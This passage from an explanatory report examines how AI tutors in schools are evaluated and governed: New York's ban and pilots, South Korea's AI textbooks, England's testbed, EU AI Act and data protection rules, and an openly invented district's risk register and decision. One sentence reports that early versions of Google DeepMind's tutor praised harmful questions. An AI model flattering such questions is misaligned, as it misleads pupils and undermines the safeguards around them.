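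Even that analysis would probably come too late for the coalition, because pupils in grades three to eight usually take the state tests in April and May, and the report is due before the results. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that a year was "not nearly enough time" to evaluate. The coalition can still learn a lot by April about other things, such as which software teachers missed, how much work the ban created and whether pupils moved their AI use to the evening.

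Enforcement may also be uneven, which would make any effect harder to detect. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reports that schools had about a week's notice. The city has also changed its position before, blocking ChatGPT in January 2023 only for the then chancellor to say by May that he was ready to "embrace" its potential (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

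The high school pilots could be more informative than the moratorium. K-12 Dive reports hopes that the pilots will use local data to explore whether the tools improve students' results. But any high school may apply, and keen schools will probably apply first. The city is still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan".

New York could fix the selection problem by choosing at random among the classes that apply. Using Edia for 20 minutes a week over 36 weeks comes to 12 hours. If students gained as much per hour as pupils in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy, scores would rise by about 0.09 standard deviations. The city would need nearly 10,000 students in each group to detect that effect reliably, assuming classes of 25 and the same similarity between classmates as earlier. New York could run a trial of that size within its cap of 50,000, though few other school systems could.

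### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried the opposite policy. In March 2025 it introduced AI digital textbooks in maths, English and computing for selected year groups. The software adapted exercises to each pupil and showed teachers how the class was doing. The government had intended to make the textbooks compulsory. After objections from parents, teachers and opposition politicians, it let schools choose for the first year, and about a third signed up.

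Some teachers and pupils complained of technical faults and extra work. In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly downgraded the software from official textbooks to supplementary material. The number of schools using it fell from 4,095 in the first semester to 2,095 in the second. Publishers, who said they had invested about 800 billion won, threatened legal action.

Take-up can collapse when a rollout depends on political support, as it did here, but these figures don't measure whether pupils learned more. Enthusiastic schools may have kept the textbooks and reluctant ones dropped them, so comparing the two groups at the end of 2025 would be badly biased. Comparing regions is more promising, because nearly every school in the city of Daegu had signed up at the start, compared with fewer than one in ten in Sejong. Researchers could check whether scores in regions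 with high and low take-up moved apart after March 2025, although one semester is a short time in which to find a difference.

Assigning regions at random in 2025 would have given the government a much clearer answer. It would also have exposed fewer pupils to the early faults, and the publishers might have invested less before anyone knew whether schools wanted the product.

### England's testbed and the dispute over "what works"

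England plans to do more testing of education technology before buying it, through an EdTech Testbed that will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges over four years. The government announced it as a £23 million programme, though more recent accounts give £24 million. According to EEF's *New partnership with the Department for Education*, the first stage will be up to 100 rapid evaluations. EEF will then spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials, or other robust evaluations, of the most promising tools.

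The second stage matters because choosing the best performers from a large field exaggerates how good they are. If 100 tools had no effect and each rapid evaluation had a standard error of 0.10, the best 15 would still show an average gain of about 0.16 by chance. A supplier chosen for the second stage could therefore report its first-stage result accurately and still be quite wrong about how well its product works.

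Sandra Leaton Gray (2026), an education researcher at University College London, argues in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* that the whole approach is too narrow and that England has become very good at answering the wrong questions. She sees AI as part of the "infrastructure of childhood", so the most important question is how children develop when they no longer need to do a task themselves, which a product evaluation can't answer. She also objects that making a few measured outcomes the main test of value pushes aside questions about relationships and inequality. EEF has had £302 million in government funding commitments, so its choice of questions influences what other researchers study.

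Ben Williamson, one of the researchers who called for a pause in 2024, makes a related criticism. He describes England as moving from prototype to pilot to national standard. Downes (2026), in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, quotes his complaint that this conflicts with the idea of AI as a "contested technology" that deserves wider democratic debate. A trial can help a government choose between tutors, but parents may want a say in whether their children have one at all.

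EEF bases its case for trials on the decisions schools already have to make. *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a scoping report for the testbed, warns that without timely evidence schools risk buying tools that do not work or that cause unintended harm. EEF's chief executive, Becky Francis, told Chantler-Hicks in early 2026 that evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". In June, EEF opened a £2.5 million fund to fill what it called an "urgent evidence gap" (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*).

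In November, EEF announced three randomised trials on a question close to Leaton Gray's, namely what happens when pupils hand their thinking over to AI. They are due to run in spring and summer 2027, with a particular focus on disadvantaged pupils:

| Pupils | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 maths | Gemini's guided mode or usual homework support, for six weeks | In class, on maths knowledge | Up to 51 |
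| Year 10 science | Guided AI, standard AI or no AI, for revision | Unaided, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
| Year 9 biology | Learning with or without AI | Retention, about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The biology trial will also examine how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI, so trials can measure more than whether a child finishes a worksheet. But Leaton Gray is right about the timescale, because a test three weeks later can't show how a pupil who has relied on AI since she was nine will think at 16. All three trials compare ways for pupils to study, so they will provide little evidence about vacancies, the value of grades or the power of suppliers.

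She is less convincing when she argues that the growth of trials hasn't solved the problems it was meant to address. The attainment gap between rich and poor pupils depends on family income, school funding and much else that EEF doesn't control, and it might have been wider without EEF's research. A better criticism is that a positive trial doesn't guarantee that ordinary schools can copy the result. After researchers rated 30 interventions on cost and effectiveness, Kraft (2026) argued in *Why the 30 best education bets miss a vital ingredient* that the bigger lesson was the importance of feasible implementation. EEF acknowledges in *Changing how we think about ‘what works’* that testing a programme as a package makes it hard to know which parts help.

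The two sides disagree more about priorities than about method. Trials are the right way to find out whether an AI tutor helps Year 9 pupils with algebra, and without them schools would have to rely on suppliers' claims. The testbed could also help answer some of the wider questions at little extra cost. With over 1,000 schools and colleges, it could record take-up by family income, link schools to national data on staff and spending, and keep following pupils after each trial ends. The government would have to fund that work now and wait years for some of the answers, but its deadline for putting AI tutors in schools is the end of 2027.

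## Turning an assessment into a decision

Some effects of an AI tutor take years to appear, but a district whose pilot ends in June has to tell its schools what will happen in September. It can extend the tutor to more schools, change how schools use it, or stop using it.

Westmark, an invented school district in an EU country, shows how this might work. It has 60 schools and 12,000 pupils aged 11 to 14. For a year, 80 randomly chosen classes of 25 in 20 of its schools used an AI maths tutor, while 80 other classes in the same schools practised as usual. The board is now deciding whether to use the tutor in all 60 schools.

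It also has to know which official procedures apply:

| Procedure | Trigger | Who does it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk | The school or district | Whether pupils learn |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A public body's first use of a high-risk AI system, under rules that apply from December 2027 | The school or district | Benefits, and most tutors |
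| Child rights impact assessment | Varies by country; usually voluntary for a school | A government, company or school | A fixed method |
| England's product safety standards | Supply of generative AI to schools and colleges | Mainly the supplier | Cost and teachers' workload |

### Data protection

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. An AI tutor that records thousands of children's mistakes will almost certainly need an assessment. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is responsible for it. For schoolwork, that is usually the school or district, even though the supplier knows far more about where the data goes.

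In the assessment, the organisation must describe how it will use the data, judge whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. It must also ask the people affected for their views "where appropriate", a condition that makes it easy for a busy school to skip this step. The European Data Protection Board published a draft template in April 2026 (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*).

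Westmark did this before its pilot, and the question of necessity led to a useful change. The tutor has to recognise a returning pupil but doesn't need her name, so schools give each pupil a code and keep the list that matches codes to names themselves.

### Is a maths tutor high-risk in EU law?

The EU's AI Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education, which Limante (2026) quotes in full:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
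- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results "steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve along the way. Only systems that contribute to summative evaluation would count as high-risk under the clause on evaluating and steering learning. An AI tutor that marks an answer, works out what the pupil hasn't understood and picks the next exercise seems to do both, but it would not count as high-risk under this clause if it only gives feedback.

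A small feature can make a tool high-risk. The draft's high-risk examples include a learning assistant that writes a report with grades after each unit, which the teacher uses to help decide final grades. Software that recommends whether a pupil should join a beginner or advanced class is also high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect the classification, so the software is still high-risk if a teacher approves its recommendation.

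A court could read the Act differently, since the Commission's guidelines don't bind it and the Act's words about steering make no exception for formative evaluation. The draft lists "automatically steering" pupils towards remedial modules as one use of an evaluation. AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) had already criticised undefined terms and contradictions in the high-risk rules, focusing on the education clause.

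Westmark's tutor suggests a grade after each unit, and some teachers in the pilot copied it into their term marks. The board asks the supplier to remove the grade and tells teachers not to use the reports for marks. This probably keeps the tutor out of the high-risk category. It also keeps the district from taking on the supplier's legal duties, which Article 25 of the Act imposes on any organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. Those duties include technical documentation that a school district would struggle to write.

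The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses on the same list. Systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An 11-year-old in Westmark's pilot could be 15 by then. One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it keeps updated.

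### What a rights assessment contains

Once the rules apply, a public body or a private provider of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the six required parts:

- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
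- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, and must update the assessment when any of these details change. Under the 2026 amendment, it can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

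This list does not cover benefits, alternatives or how much harm is too much. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. *Proposing PaFRIA* notes that Article 27 does not require involving the people affected, although a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests it. The paper proposes a participatory version of the assessment.

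Westmark writes a short assessment even though it probably doesn't have to, because listing the harms to each group is a good start on a risk register. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out five phases that any organisation can follow.

A child rights impact assessment covers more because it starts from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The convention includes rights to education, privacy, play and a say in decisions, so the assessor has to consider benefits as well as harms. In 2021, the UN committee that oversees the convention called on governments to require companies to carry out these assessments, and to use them in government decisions about digital technology. The committee's advice isn't binding, so a school's duties depend on national law. Scottish ministers, for example, must assess how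 new bills affect children's rights, but a head teacher choosing software doesn't have to do such an assessment.

In Westmark, checking the tutor against the right to rest and play draws attention to its 9pm reminders, which nobody had thought of as a harm. But this approach also lets an assessor write a reassuring paragraph about each right without measuring anything.

### England's product safety standards

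England's standards, in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), are more specific about what an AI tutor should do. It should start with hints, ask pupils to try the problem themselves, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should report how often pupils try to get it to think for them, and stop working after a time limit that pupils can't bypass. It should also avoid phrases such as "I think". If a pupil discloses something worrying, it should alert the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection.

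Under the government's standards, suppliers should assess risks, carry out a data protection assessment, test new versions before release, and run a formal complaints process. They must also support any claims about their products with robust and transparent evidence. According to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), the government drew up the standards after interviewing experts and meeting technology companies, and more than 1,000 pupils joined discussions about the latest version.

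The standards are guidance and set no pass marks. For instance, they call for "sufficient" testing without giving a number of conversations or an acceptable failure rate. *Call for Submissions*, from the department and the University of Oxford, asks for examples that show what the standards mean in practice.

Westmark is outside England, but it can copy the most useful standards into its contract. Under one of them, products should detect distress from "negative emotional cues". Westmark should take legal advice on that standard, because EU law restricts software that infers pupils' emotions.

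### A risk register with thresholds

Official procedures and voluntary ethics frameworks can both suggest what to put in a risk register, but the district has to set the limits. Westmark's board agreed these before anyone saw the pilot's results:

| Harm and route | People affected | Measure and threshold | Response if it fails | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor does the thinking, so pupils learn less | All pupils offered it | Unaided test: whole 95% interval above −0.10 standard deviations | Stop | Head of curriculum |
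| Pupils who are behind can't follow the hints | Lowest quarter on the pretest | Same test and limit, for this group alone | Change how they use it, then retest | Head of inclusion |
| A child reports abuse to the tutor and no adult acts | Any pupil | 300 scripted disclosures: an adult reads every one within two hours | Close the chat until fixed | Safeguarding lead |
| Supervising the tutor adds to teachers' work | Maths teachers | Time diaries: whole 95% interval below 20 extra minutes a week | Cut tasks or pay for the time | Head of staffing |
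| The supplier keeps pupils' conversations | Pupils and their families | An auditor finds no trace of 50 deleted test accounts after 30 days | Don't renew | Data protection officer |

Staff send the scripted disclosures from test accounts. They send 300 because a smaller test could easily miss a rare failure. If the system failed on 1% of messages, it would have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰), compared with about 61% for a test of 50.

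A register lists only harms, so the board also set a minimum benefit. The average gain on the unaided test across everyone offered the tutor had to be at least 0.05 standard deviations.

The results were:

| Outcome | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, all pupils | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | Pass |
| Learning, lowest quarter | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) | Not shown |
| Disclosures | 291 of 300 read in time | Fail |
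| Teachers' work | +8 minutes a week (−2 to 18) | Pass |
| Deletion | No trace found | Pass |

The tutoring software flagged all 300 disclosures correctly, so it would have scored perfectly on a model-level test. But nine of the alerts arrived on Friday evenings, and nobody read them until Monday.

### What the money could buy instead

The AI tutor costs Westmark €30 per pupil per year: €18 for the licence, €7 for training and technical support, €2 for teachers' extra time, and €3 for someone to read alerts in the evenings and at weekends. Small-group human tutoring would cost €900 per pupil. If it raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations, the average that Oreopoulos and Low give for tutoring programmes, each hundredth of a standard deviation would cost €30, compared with €3.75 for the AI tutor.

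This looks like an easy win for the software, but the lower end of its confidence interval is a gain of only 0.01, at which the two cost the same. The comparison also leaves out who benefits. Westmark could spend €360,000 a year in several ways:

| Use of the money | Average gain, all pupils | Average gain, lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor for all 12,000 pupils | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Human tutoring for 400 pupils in the lowest quarter | 0.01 | 0.04 |
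| AI tutor for the other 9,000, human tutoring for 100 in the lowest quarter | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Splitting the money seems best, but that conclusion relies on the estimate of −0.04, which is too uncertain to justify permanently taking the tutor away from 3,000 pupils. Some of those pupils might also hate being the only ones in class without it.

### Why not use a single score?

A district could give each result a weight, add everything up and approve the tutor if the total is positive. Westmark's average gain in learning is already a simple score of this kind. Since the lowest quarter lost 0.04, the other pupils must have gained 0.12:

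$$0.75 \times 0.12 + 0.25 \times (-0.04) = 0.08$$

If an assessment adds pupils' gains and losses into a single score, the total can be positive even though some pupils are worse off. A girl who falls further behind in algebra gets nothing from her classmate's better mark. A single score also leaves out the most useful finding, which is that one group may need a different arrangement.

There is a serious case for adding up a product's effects. The board has to make trade-offs anyway, and if it never states its weights, nobody can challenge them or check that it treats similar products alike. Health services compare very different treatments by the years of healthy life they add per pound. A rule that no group may lose could also block a good tutor by chance. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.05 in each of ten groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent,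 there is an 82% chance that at least one group will appear to lose.

Westmark can deal with chance by naming a few groups in advance, allowing a small margin, and treating an unclear result as a reason to change the arrangement and test again. It can also use weights as a check. A loss in the lowest quarter would have to count nine times as much as an equal gain elsewhere to bring the learning total down to zero, and board members can sensibly debate whether it should count that much.

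Assessors can't offset a child's unanswered message about abuse against better algebra marks. Any weighting between the two would be arbitrary, and the choice of weighting would decide the result, so this harm needs its own limit. Adding up harms and benefits is fairer when both fall on the same person, such as a teacher who spends 20 minutes reading alerts but saves 12 on marking.

### Westmark's decision

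The board decides to change how the tutor is used and to extend it to 20 more schools. It will decide on the last 20 later. Pupils can't use the chat until the district has repeated the test of 300 disclosures and somebody is on duty to read evening and weekend alerts. The supplier must also turn off the 9pm reminders.

The board runs another trial for pupils in the lowest quarter. In a randomly chosen half of the classes, these pupils use the tutor while their teacher sits with them, and in the other half they practise as usual. With 320 classes in the 40 schools, the 95% interval for this group's estimate should narrow from about ±0.10 to about ±0.07.

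If the average effect had been 0.02, the board would have stopped, because the tutor would have missed the minimum benefit even if every harm had been under control. If the lowest quarter had clearly passed and staff had read every disclosure in time, the board could have offered the tutor to all 60 schools.

### After approval

Westmark's approval lapses after one year unless the board renews it. Staff check logins and alerts after a month, and unaided test scores at the end of each term. The full review takes place two months before the contract's notice date, so the district still has time to cancel.

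Results from the scripted tests, including the one on disclosures, no longer apply when the model changes, so the district repeats those tests before pupils use the new model. If the old model gave away the answer in 20 of 400 scripted conversations and the new one does so in 36, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 3% of the time. The deletion test result remains valid if the supplier stores data in the same way. Westmark's contract requires a test account and 30 days' notice of a new model. The supplier might not be able to keep the old model running if another company owns it.

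The district also needs a complaints process that pupils can use without going through the teacher who set the work. Few complaints may mean that there are few problems or that pupils don't know how to complain. If one school sends 30 complaints a term and a similar school sends none, someone should visit the second school and ask pupils what they would do if the tutor upset them.

Incidents need faster action than complaints. Staff should record near misses too, such as an alert that a teacher noticed only by luck. If pupils' conversations leak, the district normally has 72 hours from discovering the leak to tell the data protection authority. After any serious incident, the safeguarding lead can switch off the tutor the same day without waiting for a board meeting.

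### Who should assess?

In *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, Emanuel Moss and colleagues criticise the way organisations assess algorithms. They argue that assessors choose which impacts to define and measure, and that these may differ from the harms people experience. They also see accountability as a relationship in which an organisation has to explain itself to others who can question it and impose consequences, so a company is not accountable if it alone chooses the impacts, measures them and judges the results.

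Developers of educational AI often assess their own products. Google DeepMind assessed its own LearnLM-Tutor. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI software for teachers, published a table showing how it meets each of England's safety standards, and says its chief executive and technology chief helped the government develop them. Oak National Academy's interim AI quality and safety principal wrote a post titled *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* (Urquhart). Teachmate and Oak may well be right, but a school would need someone else to check their claims.

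Buyers have conflicts of interest too. The official who persuaded Westmark to try the tutor will look foolish if it fails, so they could easily decide that Friday evenings are outside the pilot's scope.

Insiders know a product best and can fix it quickly, which is a good reason to require suppliers to test their products, but not to let them make the final judgement. Google DeepMind's team, for example, found that early versions of its tutor praised harmful questions, which an outsider might have taken months to notice. Outside evaluators can also be biased, since a firm that wants more work from a supplier has a reason to please it. It helps if somebody other than the supplier pays, as the Education Endowment Foundation did for the trial of Oak's planning tool, and if the evaluator can publish without the supplier's permission.

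Even when measurement is independent, someone has to choose which impacts to measure. That trial was independent and covered planning time, but it didn't test whether new teachers learned to plan. Westmark therefore divides the work. A panel of pupils, parents and teachers chooses what goes in the register, and a parent proposed the row on disclosures. The panel is much like the coalition assessing New York's AI pilots. A university team analyses the results and has the right to publish them. The supplier provides data and can correct factual errors. The board decides, and must reply in writing if it overrules the panel.

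The university team costs Westmark €40,000, or about €3 for each of its 12,000 pupils. A district with three schools couldn't afford that alone, but several small districts using the same tutor could share an evaluator if they agreed on the thresholds first.
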